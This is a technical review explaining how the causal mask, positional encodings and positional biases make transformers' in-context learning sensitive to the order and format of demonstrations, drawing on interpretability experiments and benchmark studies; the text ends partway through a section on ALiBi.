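# Why in-context learning is sensitive to order and format: mechanistic accounts

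## In-context learning, the parts of a transformer, and the behaviour to be explained

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from its prompt and carry it out, with no change to the model's weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, trace the term to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, the one that introduced GPT-3. In the usual form, a few worked examples come first and a new case follows for the model to complete:

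```
The soup was cold -> bar
We laughed the whole evening -> foo
The room smelled of damp -> bar
Our guide knew every street -> foo
I would happily go again ->
```

A capable model continues with foo. The first four lines are demonstrations, each an input followed by its label. The last line is the query, and the tokens foo and bar after the arrows are the label tokens. Nothing in ordinary text links foo with a pleasant evening, so the model has to get the link from the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses prompts of this kind for the same reason.

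The four demonstrations support foo equally well whatever their order and whether they use arrows or colons. But moving the two bar lines to the end, or replacing the arrow with "Label:", changes the probability a language model gives to foo, sometimes enough to change its answer. Order sensitivity is a change in output when the same demonstrations appear in a different order. Format sensitivity is a change in output when the separators, wording or layout differ but the content does not.

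### Inside a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the prompt above, the answer depends on the vector at the last arrow.

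Two kinds of component write into the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Gao and Gao analysed, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total.

A head has four learned matrices. From the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ (after a normalising step) it computes a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key vector $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the head's output at $i$, are

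$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Query and key together determine where the head takes information from. The value determines what it takes, and the output matrix $W_O$ determines how that information enters the residual stream at position $i$. (The vocabulary is unfortunate. Every position has a query vector, and these vectors have no special connection with the query at the end of the prompt.)

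Suppose a head's query vector at the last arrow encodes "pleasant", and its key vectors at the label tokens encode the sentiment of the sentence before each one. The head then puts most of its weight on the two foo tokens and copies foo to the last arrow. A head that does this is a reader head. Its weights must add up to one even when no key matches the query, so a head with nothing to retrieve often puts its attention on the first token of the prompt, which then serves as an attention sink.

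The sums in the formula run only over positions up to $i$, a restriction called the causal mask. The model is trained to predict the next token, and if it could look ahead, it would simply copy the answer. In the example prompt, the vector at the first bar can therefore depend on "The soup was cold" but not on any later token, while the vector at the last foo can depend on all four demonstrations.

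Positional encodings are a second source of order. Without them, the match between a query and a key would depend only on the contents of the two residual-stream vectors. The earliest transformers added a position vector to each embedding. Most current open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, rotate the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their position, so the match also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

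An MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. It has no access to other positions, so its output at the last arrow can depend on the order of the demonstrations only if attention heads have already moved information about that order there.

### The margin and three ways of looking inside

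Accuracy can miss large effects of order and format. If a new order cuts the odds of foo over bar from twenty to one down to two to one, the answer stays the same and so does accuracy. Mechanistic work therefore usually relies on the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the alternative. With natural logarithms, the margin is measured in nats, and a margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other. The margin can also be split into parts, because each head and each MLP adds its own vector to the residual stream, and one can compute what each contributes to the final logit. In Gao and Gao's accounting, these contributions add up to the model's actual logit to within 0.05 nats.

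Ablation measures what a component contributes by removing its output. Some researchers replace the output with zero. Gao and Gao replace a head's output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes information specific to the current prompt and avoids giving later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Removing any twenty heads harms performance somewhat, so they compare each chosen group with random heads from the same layers. Ablation alone doesn't show what information a head carried, and it can understate the head's role when other heads compensate.

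Activation patching tests what an internal vector carries. Suppose we change "The soup was cold" in the example prompt to "The soup was superb", still followed by bar. The changed prompt is evidence for the opposite labelling, so the margin drops. We then run the original prompt again, but replace the vector at the first bar, in one chosen layer, with the corresponding vector from the changed prompt. If this lowers the margin by half as much as changing the prompt did, that vector carries about half of the effect.

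Gao and Gao point out that if two prompts differ only at the label tokens, patching the keys and values of all label tokens in every layer reproduces the whole difference in any transformer, because the prompts are otherwise identical. Only patches confined to some layers, heads or positions are informative. Reordering makes patching harder because demonstrations vary in length, so a reordered prompt seldom lines up with the original token for token. The experimenter has to pair positions by role (the label of the soup review, say) or build demonstrations of equal length.

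The logit lens is the simplest of these tools. It applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the model and lists the tokens that the vector would favour if it went straight to the output. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single attention heads. The output of one head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to "cities" when the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is", and also when the prompt only lists England with London and Korea with Seoul before asking about Japan. A later layer may use the vector for something the lens does not reveal, so such a reading is better treated as a hypothesis to test. Yang and colleagues patched the average output of such heads into prompts that contained only the bare word, such as "Japan:", and accuracy on the task rose.

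### How large the effects are

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, and tried all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy, while others gave around 50%, the level of guessing. A good order for one model was not necessarily good for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version, and the rankings of the 24 orders by two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05. Most of the bad orders led the model to predict one label far too often. Scale helped on some tasks but not on others. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across runs was 0.6 points on SST-2 and 7.3 on Subj, a task of separating subjective from objective sentences.

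Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, did the equivalent for layout. They wrote a grammar of formats that differ only in separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They held the demonstrations and their order constant, sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks, and ran them on Llama-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. The gap between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 accuracy points and reached 76 with Llama-2-13B. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another.

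The order effect is smaller on average in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B up to Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5 Nano, with ten sets of demonstrations and ten orders of each. Changing the order moved accuracy by a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average. On AG News, a dataset of news topics that Lu and colleagues also used, the average was 2.7 points, against 11.9 for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.7 for the largest GPT-3 in the earlier study. The comparison is rough, and the older figures may include some variation between sets of demonstrations. Larger models are slightly more stable in some families. In Qwen2.5, the standard deviation falls from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion, but in Llama 3 the 8-billion model is the least stable of the three sizes.

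Li and colleagues argue that a two-point change in accuracy from reordering is large, because swapping in entirely different demonstrations moved accuracy by only 2.3 points, and in GPT-5 Nano order mattered more than the choice of demonstrations. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the mean loss and treats the effect as minor. Neither figure measures how often individual answers change. If a new order corrects thirty answers and spoils thirty others, accuracy stays the same, but a mechanistic account still has to explain why sixty answers changed.

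Researchers disagree about how much format affects performance. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the effect comes from the scoring. They varied the instructions and the answer format over 12 templates and scored the same models in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when they compared the log-probabilities of the answer options, but only half a point when another language model judged the written answers. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found something similar with five output formats. The gap between the best and worst formats was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 for Phi-4, but when asked for strict JSON, Phi-4 opened 85% of its outputs with a code fence that the answer extractor could not handle. This extraction failure has little to do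 with how a model reads demonstrations.

The scoring argument does not explain the whole effect. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions per dataset, each under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, every template led to the same verdict. For the rest, at least one template changed whether the model was right. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for antonyms of the same words while varying the wording of the instructions and the number of examples, and accuracy differed by a factor of four. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning raises average performance but does not remove most of the sensitivity, although its figures for the size of the effect rely on Llama-2. The foo/bar margin needs no answer extractor, but it is still a comparison of log-probabilities, the kind of score Hua and colleagues distrust. It is most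 reliable when the demonstrations have already made some label the obvious next token.

More demonstrations change the picture, in a direction that depends on the task. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, compared classification with chain-of-thought prompts, in which each demonstration includes the reasoning that leads to its answer. They shuffled each set of demonstrations five times and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. In classification the order effect shrank as demonstrations accumulated, as earlier studies had also reported. In mathematical and narrative reasoning it grew. A repeat on freshly sampled demonstrations gave a less even result:

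| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | Most tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (128) |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (128) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (90) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (90) |

The entries are standard deviations in accuracy points. The standard deviation ends well above its starting value in two of the models, but not in Qwen3-14B, and it peaks early in Llama-3.1-8B. Each estimate comes from only five shuffles, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The contrast with classification looks sound, but these numbers don't establish steady growth in every reasoning model.

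Chung and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning demonstrations work like a curriculum and that abrupt changes of topic disrupt it. They represented each demonstration as a point in an embedding space and ordered the same set in two ways, one that moves smoothly through the space and one with sharp turns. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% on the smooth order and 72.7% on the abrupt one. With 128, the gap was 0.6 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that order matters more as demonstrations accumulate. The 16-shot result is still useful because GPT-5.2 is far stronger than the open models used in most of this research. Li and colleagues could not include the full GPT-5 or the Claude models in their study because of cost and limited access.

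### What permits it, what produces it, and why training left it there

Explanations of this behaviour often seem to contradict each other when they are answering different questions.

A transformer's output can depend on the order of the demonstrations only if some part of the architecture distinguishes one order from another. The causal mask and the positional encodings both do this, so both are candidate sources of the sensitivity. But a model can represent two orders differently and still give the same answer. In three synthetic tasks where a model has to chain rules together, *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that the more accurate models had internal representations that separated the different rule orders more clearly. This is a correlation, and in the setting with the longest chains it became inconclusive once the analysis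 controlled for model size. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a model must lose track of order to answer consistently.

Another question is which components produce the change in a given prompt. Swapping the last two demonstrations in the example lowers the margin, and researchers can use ablation and patching to look for the heads and MLPs responsible. These may differ between prompts and between models, and Lu and colleagues' finding that good orders do not transfer is some reason to expect this.

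Another question is why training left the sensitivity in place. Training could have adjusted the weights until the differences cancelled before they reached the output. Perhaps this would not have helped the model predict the training text, or would even have made its predictions worse, since in most writing the order of sentences carries meaning and a later statement often corrects an earlier one. Researchers can decide between these possibilities by training models on altered data or with an altered architecture, but not by dissecting a finished model.

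An answer to one of these questions is easy to mistake for an answer to another. For example, a patching experiment might trace a change in the model's answer to a single head that favours the label of the last demonstration. This would not rule out the causal mask or the positional encodings as causes, because the head could not have picked out the last label without at least one of them.

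## How causal masking makes the order of demonstrations matter

The causal mask can make a transformer's answer depend on the order of its demonstrations, even in a model with no positional encodings. If such a model also has no causal mask, the order has no effect.

### Attention with neither mask nor positions

Without the mask, the sums in the attention formula run over every position in the prompt, and without positional encodings the weights depend only on the contents of the vectors. If we shuffle the tokens before the last arrow, the sum at the last arrow has the same terms in a different order, so its total doesn't change. Every other token's output also stays the same and moves with the token to its new position. The MLP acts on each position separately, so its output for each token is unchanged too. The second layer therefore receives the same vectors in shuffled order, and the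 argument repeats up to the last layer. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states as a theorem that shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way and has no other effect.

A model with neither a causal mask nor positional encodings treats its prompt as an unordered set of tokens. If we swap the labels, so that the soup review is labeled foo and the evening review bar, the prompt still contains the same tokens. The model would be insensitive to the order of demonstrations, but it would also be useless for in-context learning because it could not connect a label with its sentence. Ideally, a model would be sensitive to the order of tokens within each demonstration but not to the order of the demonstrations. The standard causal mask and standard positional encodings each introduce both kinds of order together.

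### One masked layer, then two

Suppose the model now has a causal mask but still no positional encodings. Let A be "The soup was cold -> bar" and B be "We laughed the whole evening -> foo", with the query after them. In the first layer, the last arrow can attend to all of A and B in either order. It averages plain token embeddings, which contain no information about neighbouring tokens, so the result is the same for AB and BA. Irie (2025) explains this case in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, and *Position Coupling* (2024) states it as a proposition: a one-layer causal model without positional encodings predicts the same next token for any rearrangement that leaves the final token in place. Such a model cannot learn addition, because "12 + 34 =" and "21 + 43 =" contain the same digits and signs but have different sums.

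But the first layer's output at the two label tokens already depends on the order. In the order AB, the vector at foo can include information about the soup review, while the vector at bar depends on A alone. In the order BA, the vector at bar can include information about the evening review, while the vector at foo depends on B alone. The second layer computes its total at the last arrow from these vectors, so the total generally differs between the two orders, and that difference affects later layers.

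A small calculation shows how this can change an answer. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analyse a simplified attention layer that has no softmax and whose weights they choose by hand. Each demonstration is a single token holding an input vector $x$ and a label $y$. Every position $j$ keeps a prediction $p_j$, which starts at zero, and each layer updates it:

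$$p_j \leftarrow p_j + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i \le j} (y_i - p_i)\; x_i \cdot x_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\eta$ is a step size. Each demonstration adds the difference between its label and its current prediction to the receiving position, in proportion to the similarity between the two positions. The query has no label and adds nothing. In an example with two demonstrations and $\eta = 1$, A has the label +1 and B has −1. Their input vectors have length one, their similarity to each other is 0.5, and the query's similarity to each is 0.8.

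| | A after layer 1 | B after layer 1 | Query after layer 1 | Query after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, order AB | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Mask, order BA | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.10 |
| No mask, either order | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence is evenly balanced, and without the mask the prediction for the query stays at zero. With the mask, it leans towards the label of whichever demonstration comes last. In the order AB, the prediction at B has already moved towards A's label, which is the opposite of B's. This leaves it further from its target than the prediction at A is, so B contributes more to the query's prediction in the second layer. This effect depends on the similarity between A and B. If the similarity were −0.5, the prediction would lean towards the first demonstration's label, and if it were zero, the order would make no difference.

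In practice, deep causal models learn to use the order information the mask provides. Irie notes that the 12- to 42-layer language models he and his colleagues trained without positional encodings in 2019 performed well. So removing the positional encodings from a modern model would not make it insensitive to order.

### Whether demonstrations draw on earlier ones

This matters only if trained models move information from one demonstration to the next. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma-2 2B on five simple tasks, such as giving the capital of a country or the past tense of a verb. To cut an attention path between two positions, they replaced its keys and values with ones from a prompt of random words. They first kept only the paths from each input to its own label, and from the labels and the query to the final separator (the counterpart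 of the last arrow). With only these paths, each demonstration's vectors contain nothing about the others.

The restricted model kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals. When the prompt held ten demonstrations, restoring some of the paths between them recovered at least 90% on every task. Those paths operate mostly in the lower half of the network, and the final separator collects from the label tokens mostly in the middle and upper layers, which is the order the two-layer argument depends on.

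The information passed along these paths is fairly generic, though. In the country task, Bakalova and colleagues could swap in the vectors of other valid countries and capitals without harming accuracy, so the later demonstrations seem to receive little more than "these are countries" and "these are cities". Any demonstration of the task supplies that information, so exchanging two of them should change little.

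The paths matter more when demonstrations differ in how much they reveal about the task. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs were like "put", whose past tense is identical to the present, so these demonstrations also fitted a copying task. The full model scored 95%, and the restricted one 56%. Further patching showed that the three clear demonstrations have to carry information about the presence of the ambiguous ones. The mask prevents a clear demonstration at the start of the prompt from doing this. Such prompts should therefore work better with the clear demonstrations late, which a reordering experiment could check.

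### Causal and prefix models compared

If the causal mask makes order matter, models that don't apply it within the prompt should be less sensitive to the order of demonstrations. Prefix models allow full attention among the prompt tokens and apply the mask only to the text they generate. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared three prefix models with four causal ones on SST-5, which grades film reviews on five levels, and on 43 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested each case with ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. Among the cases where a majority vote over the orders gave the right answer, they counted those that at least one order got wrong.

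| Model | Attention within the prompt | SST-5 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, 3B | full | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, 11B | full | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2, 20B | full | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | causal | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | causal | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | causal | 44.9% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | causal | 54.1% | 18.3% |

The gap is large and appears on both datasets. Xiang and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested four demonstrations in all 24 orders. They also moved one demonstration to different positions in the prompt and compared the resulting vectors for one of its tokens. The similarity typically stayed above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL but fell as low as 0.55 in Llama-2-chat 7B. The vector differed most when the demonstration came first and had no others to attend to, which fits the masking account well.

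The comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask, however, because the two groups of models, which date from 2022 and 2023, differ in other ways that could affect order sensitivity. The Flan models have a separate encoder and decoder, encode position differently, and learned in pretraining to fill in missing spans of text. Their developers then tuned them on a large collection of labelled tasks, some of it in the form of prompts with demonstrations. The Llama and Vicuna models learned to predict the next token and went through chat tuning. Flan-T5-XXL is also right on only 36% of SST-5 reviews by majority vote, and a weak model can look steady by giving the same label whatever the prompt. Low accuracy is a less likely explanation for Flan-UL2, which is the most accurate of the seven on SST-5 and still among the steadiest.

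Ding and colleagues ran a much cleaner comparison. They pretrained pairs of decoder-only T5 models from scratch with the same data and recipe, one with full attention in the prompt and one with the causal mask. At the largest size, the prefix model scored 39.5% on MMLU with five demonstrations, and the causal model scored 30.5%. At the smallest size, the two scored almost the same, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The lower accuracy doesn't establish that the causal model is more sensitive to order, because a model that was simply worse overall could produce the same gap. Shuffling the demonstrations for one of these matched pairs would come much closer to settling whether the mask causes order sensitivity.

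### When the mask hides the evidence

The best evidence that the mask affects answers comes from moving a passage rather than reordering demonstrations. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested multiple-choice reading questions with the passage placed either before or after the question and its four options. Across four datasets and 21 causal models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. When the passage comes last, the mask stops the option tokens from attending to it, so their vectors contain nothing about it. The final token can attend to both, but it has to match the passage against options that the model encoded without access to the passage.

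Ok and Lee considered two other explanations. One is that the models forget the options by the end of the passage, but when asked to repeat them, the models recalled 94.7% with the passage last and 93.5% with it first. The other is that training data usually put the passage first. Instruction-tuned models, which have seen more prompts in that order, showed the same gap as their base versions, and five demonstrations of the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points on average. Ok and Lee conclude that training data is not the primary cause. It is too early to dismiss that explanation, because base models also learn from text in which passages come before questions, and in Qwen3-0.6B five demonstrations raised accuracy by 11 points, compared with an original gap of 15.

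Several interventions test the mask more directly:

- Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to it. Average accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% of the passage-last order that the block was supposed to imitate. The Qwen models account for the excess. They lost about 40 points, and several dropped to the level of guessing, which suggests that the block damaged them in other ways. The Llama and Gemma models lost about 13 and 11 points, close to their natural gaps of 13 and 14.
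- They then patched option vectors from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last one, in the middle and later layers. This recovered 6.0 of the 14.7 points on average. The Qwen and Gemma models gained 9 and 7 points, but the Llama models lost about one.
- Repeating the options after the passage needs no surgery and gives the repeated tokens access to it. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points on average, and every one of the 21 models improved.

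The repetition result is the most convincing of these, because it leaves the model's internals alone and works in every family. A comparison of architectures points the same way. Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by gradual denoising and allows attention in both directions, had almost no gap. FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention at all but processes text strictly from left to right, had a gap of 18 points. So the mask is one instance of a broader limitation that any strictly left-to-right model shares. (Ok and Lee also cite BERT-style models, which had no gap, but those models scored at the level of guessing in both orders.)

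Permuting demonstrations is a milder change than moving the passage. Each demonstration contains its own evidence, and the vector at its label can attend to its input whatever the order. The query comes last and can attend to every demonstration. A new order therefore removes only some of the comparison between demonstrations, whereas putting the passage last prevents the options from attending to the text they depend on. Putting the query before the demonstrations would be a closer parallel. Ok and Lee's result shows that forming vectors without later information can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but the 14.7-point drop is not an estimate of the effect of reordering demonstrations.

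### Size and direction

The mask also doesn't determine how large the effect is. Ok and Lee acknowledge that it restricts the vectors at the options but not the final prediction, since a good enough final step could make up for what those vectors lack. Gemini 3 Flash, which they scored on its written answers, had a gap of 11.8 points when it answered directly and 2.0 points when it reasoned step by step first. The reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt, so the model can compare the options with the passage as it generates them.

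Xiang and colleagues tested their four causal models with ten demonstrations on SST-2 and on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Of the answers that were correct under most orders, 6 to 8% on SST-2 and 45 to 75% on QQP were wrong under at least one order. The mask was the same for both tasks, so the difference probably comes from how strongly the models favor the correct label. Their accuracy on SST-2 is about 93%, which suggests that most answers there can withstand a shift that would change a close one on QQP. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the effect of order with the mask still in place.

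The mask also doesn't make any one order better in general. Ten demonstrations form 45 pairs, and in every order only one member of each pair can attend to the other. One order can be better than another only if it matters which member can attend, as it does with the ambiguous verbs. Whether it matters depends on the task and on what the model has learned. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that how well each of 24 orders ranked in one size of GPT-3 was almost unrelated to how well it ranked in another, although both sizes have the same kind of mask.

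In Ok and Lee's results, moving the passage to the end lowered accuracy by 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A, the furthest from the passage, but by only 9.9 points when it was option D, the nearest. They attribute the smaller drop to D's closeness to the passage. But the mask hides the passage from all four options equally, so a preference tied to distance or position must be adding to the mask's effect.

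## Why the first and last parts of a prompt weigh most

A model with a positional bias gives some parts of its prompt more weight than others because of their position, regardless of their content. Primacy is a bias towards the start, and recency is a bias towards the end. Many language models show both, so a graph of influence against position is U-shaped. If the first and last demonstrations weigh more than the rest, reordering the demonstrations changes which ones get the extra weight.

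### All 120 orders of five demonstrations

In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern inside the model. They took five demonstrations and one query, built a prompt for each of the 120 possible orders of the demonstrations, and recorded the last-layer vector at the final token. They did this with several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, on tasks ranging from sentiment classification to reversing a string of letters.

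When they projected the 120 vectors onto a plane, prompts with the same first demonstration landed close together, and prompts with the same last demonstration did too, though less closely. A projection can distort distances, so they also grouped the full vectors into 20 clusters, the number of ways to choose a first and last demonstration from five. For each of the five positions in a cluster, they counted how often the most common demonstration appeared there. On average, this count was highest for the first position, dipped in the middle and rose again for the last.

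They also measured each token's influence by the size of the derivative of the final vector with respect to that token's embedding. A large derivative means that a small change to the embedding would change the final vector a lot. They left out the final token and averaged the derivatives over each tenth of the prompt. The averages again formed a U, higher at the start than at the end. The rise at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because with five demonstrations the last tenth of the prompt is mostly the query. The clustering doesn't have this problem, since all 120 prompts ended with the same query.

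Distant vectors can still give the same answer, but Pham and colleagues also tested behaviour more directly, by searching for good prompts. For each query they used four demonstrations from a pool of six, which allows 360 prompts, counting order. On letter reversal, Llama-2-7B answered 98.5% of queries correctly when an oracle picked the best prompt for each, and 4.5% when it picked the worst. A search that sampled from the clusters instead of trying every prompt took 92% less time and reached 95.6% accuracy. This would be expected if prompts in the same cluster lead to similar answers. But they report no result for an equally small set of prompts drawn at random, which might have done as well.

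### How early tokens gain influence with depth

The causal mask alone can produce primacy. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the positions before it. After one layer, the last position holds a quarter of each token, while the first token makes up all of position 1, half of position 2 and a third of position 3. In the second layer, the last position again takes a quarter from each position, so the first token's share there rises from 25% to $\frac14(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14)$, or 52%.

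| Share at the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 1 layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Attention only, 2 layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Half attention, half residual, 3 layers | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this drift also occurs when attention is uneven. Their main theorem covers a stack of causal attention layers without residual connections, MLPs or positional encodings. As the stack gets deeper, the first token's share at every position tends to 100%, provided the weight matrices stay within bounds. This happens because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every layer passes on a little more of the first token, while the first position receives nothing from any other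 position. In a prefix model, the weight converges on the whole prefix, and each prefix token keeps a share.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory in small attention-only networks, not in pretrained models. The networks learned to find a query's label among eight item-label pairs, and during training the relevant pair was equally likely to appear in any position. At test time, the same item appeared in two positions, and the researchers compared accuracy when the correct label was in the earlier or the later one. The networks were more accurate when it was in the earlier position, and this bias grew with the number of layers.

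Pham and colleagues give a related proof of the clustering by first demonstration. They treat depth as continuous time, so each token's vector moves gradually towards a weighted average of the vectors it attends to. They keep every vector at length one, so it lies on a sphere, and set all value matrices to the identity. They rely on an earlier mathematical result that the vectors converge exponentially fast to a single point if they all start in the same half of the sphere. Under the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector follows the same path in any two prompts that begin with that token. All the other vectors converge towards it, so the final vectors of the two prompts must converge towards each other (Proposition 4.1).

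Real transformers are far from these assumptions. Their value matrices differ between heads and layers, MLPs also change the vectors, and they have only a few dozen layers. A more serious problem is that the proposition requires only a shared first token. "The soup was cold" and "The room smelled of damp" both begin with "The", so prompts that open with either sentence would converge to the same point, regardless of the query. Llama models normally receive the same start marker before every prompt, so all 120 orders would converge to one point instead of forming clusters. The proposition shows how depth could erase the differences between prompts. To explain the clusters, it would have to show that differences in the middle of the prompt fade sooner than differences at the start.

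### What keeps later tokens in play

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models don't collapse onto the first token. Their theorem leaves out the residual stream. The last row of the table includes it by letting each position keep half of its own vector at every layer. The final token then has more weight than the two before it, and the shares form a lopsided U.

Even in this version, the first token dominates if the stack is deep enough. With the same half-and-half mixing, 24 layers would give it over 99%. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on the total amount of mixing. Let $\lambda_t$ be the share of layer $t$'s output that comes from attention rather than the residual stream. Under boundedness conditions like those of Wu and colleagues, the first token's share approaches 100% if the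 sum of $\lambda_t$ over infinitely many layers is infinite. If the sum is finite, later positions keep some of their own content. Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens in them, but it does suggest measuring $\lambda_t$.

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured $\lambda_t$ in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They combined it with each model's average attention pattern to predict how much each position influences the next token, then compared the prediction with the influence measured from derivatives on three text collections. The error is the average distance that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. It was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with half-and-half mixing and 0.09 with the measured $\lambda_t$. They also scaled the attention output up or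 down in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons.

This is good evidence that the theory describes how information moves through pretrained models. It is weaker evidence that the architecture alone produces the U, because the $\lambda_t$ come from trained weights, and the attention patterns do too in the models with rotary encodings. The researchers also do not claim that the profile explains accuracy on any task.

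Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, removes training from the picture. In a network with random weights, queries and keys have no systematic relation, so attention is nearly even, as in the table. For a long prompt and $H$ attention-only layers, the influence of a token at relative position $x$ (0 at the start, 1 at the end) is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

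Residual connections turn this into a weighted sum of such terms for 1 to $H$ layers, plus a spike at the final token. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, ranking the positions by measured derivative gave almost the same order as the formula, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary encodings made almost no difference.

But the spike covers only the final token. None of the other terms rises towards the end, so influence only falls before that token, and token 3 has the smallest share in the table. In the foo/bar prompt, the final token is the query's arrow, so the formula predicts that in an untrained model, the last demonstration has the least influence of all. It can't explain why Pham and colleagues found clusters that share a last demonstration.

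Training seems to supply the missing part. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, Chowdhury found that the spike had spread over the final 10 to 15% of the tokens. When he joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the pretrained model also had sharp peaks of influence at the joins, which the untrained model lacked. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after it. Chowdhury takes this as a sign that standard training fails to overcome a bias built into the architecture, but the tenfold increase is equally consistent with training that rewards the bias. Results from one half-billion-parameter model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

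### How positional encodings can favour nearby tokens

Some encodings favour recent tokens by design. ALiBi, which the BLOOM and MPT models use, subtracts a penalty from the attention score for every token of distance. If the penalty per token is $m$, Wu and colleagues show that in an attention-only stack of depth $t$ the influence of a token $x$ places back is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

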